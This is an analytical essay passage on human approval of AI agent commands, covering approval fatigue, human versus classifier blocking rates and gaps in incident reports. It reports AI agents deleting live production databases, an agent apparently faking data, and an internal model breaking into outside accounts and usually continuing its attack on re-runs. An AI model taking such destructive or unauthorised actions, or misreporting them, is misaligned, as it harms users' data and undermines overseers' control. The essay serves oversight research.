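A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the commands they approve. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer approves 99.9% of them. To test whether reviewers are checking, an experimenter has to include commands they should reject.

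Anthropic compared how often human testers and a classifier stopped dangerous commands, according to the software blog Hyrax. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The decline from 17% to 5% fits that description, although testers who click quickly may also get through the most requests. But fatigue within a session can't explain most of the misses, because testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even at the start. They may have arrived with the habit of approving, or may not have recognised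 the danger. More rest or fewer requests would help with the habit, but people who can't tell what a command will do need clearer requests.

Anthropic published the comparison with the classifier in support of its own product, and a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands is only useful if it doesn't block too many harmless ones. Still, the gap is so large that having people approve every command looks like a poor safeguard.

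People might stop reading approval requests because so few are dangerous. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A careful user then spends about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command found. Approving without reading gives the right answer the other 9,999 times, so nothing corrects the habit until a dangerous request arrives. The user may then be worse off than with no requests, because the log records a human approval for an action that no human considered.

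The wording of a permission request also affects how easily a user can catch a mistake. If PocketOS's agent had asked for permission, the user might have seen a command containing `volumeDelete` and a long identifier. An attentive programmer would probably have stopped at "delete", but couldn't have learned from the identifier that the volume held every customer's bookings. A request that said "Delete the live database used by the booking service" would be much harder to approve by accident.

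Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. This may mean people read plans more carefully, since plans are few and describe the work in ordinary terms. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

The evidence favours asking for confirmation rarely and describing the effect of the action. Railway's dashboard collects changes into a batch for the user to review before any take effect, which replaces many small questions with one larger one. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete for itself. This would suit a deletion that happens twice a year, but if every routine command required it, people would soon confirm those without reading too.

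### What incident reports leave out

An incident report describes one failure but doesn't give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's search comes closest to supplying that number, and the resulting rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs out of 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the risk that an agent with an open connection will misuse it, because most of the 481 million transcripts, and possibly some of the 141,000 runs, involved no comparable opportunity to cause harm.

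Reports also lack comparison cases. Nobody knows how many agents met mismatched login details that week and asked for help, or how many people have deleted the wrong volume by hand. A single run can also be misleading. One of Anthropic's internal models broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, it usually kept attacking, so the original run alone would give too favourable a picture of how the model behaves once it understands the situation. Very few organisations can repeat an incident in this way.

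The first accounts of all four incidents also turned out to be wrong or incomplete on an important point, whether about lost data, the model's reasons or what it had accessed. Corrections don't always reach the public records. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor, lists permanent data loss as a consequence, although Lemkin got the data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported the recovery at PocketOS, but copies of Crane's original post still describe the data as missing.

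The most serious gap concerns failures that nobody noticed. People heard about the two deletions quickly because a business stopped working. The intrusions caused no visible interruption, and the developers discovered them weeks or months later by searching their own records. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' test runs as far back as November 2025. A refund sent to the wrong customer causes no outage, so it may never appear in an incident report.
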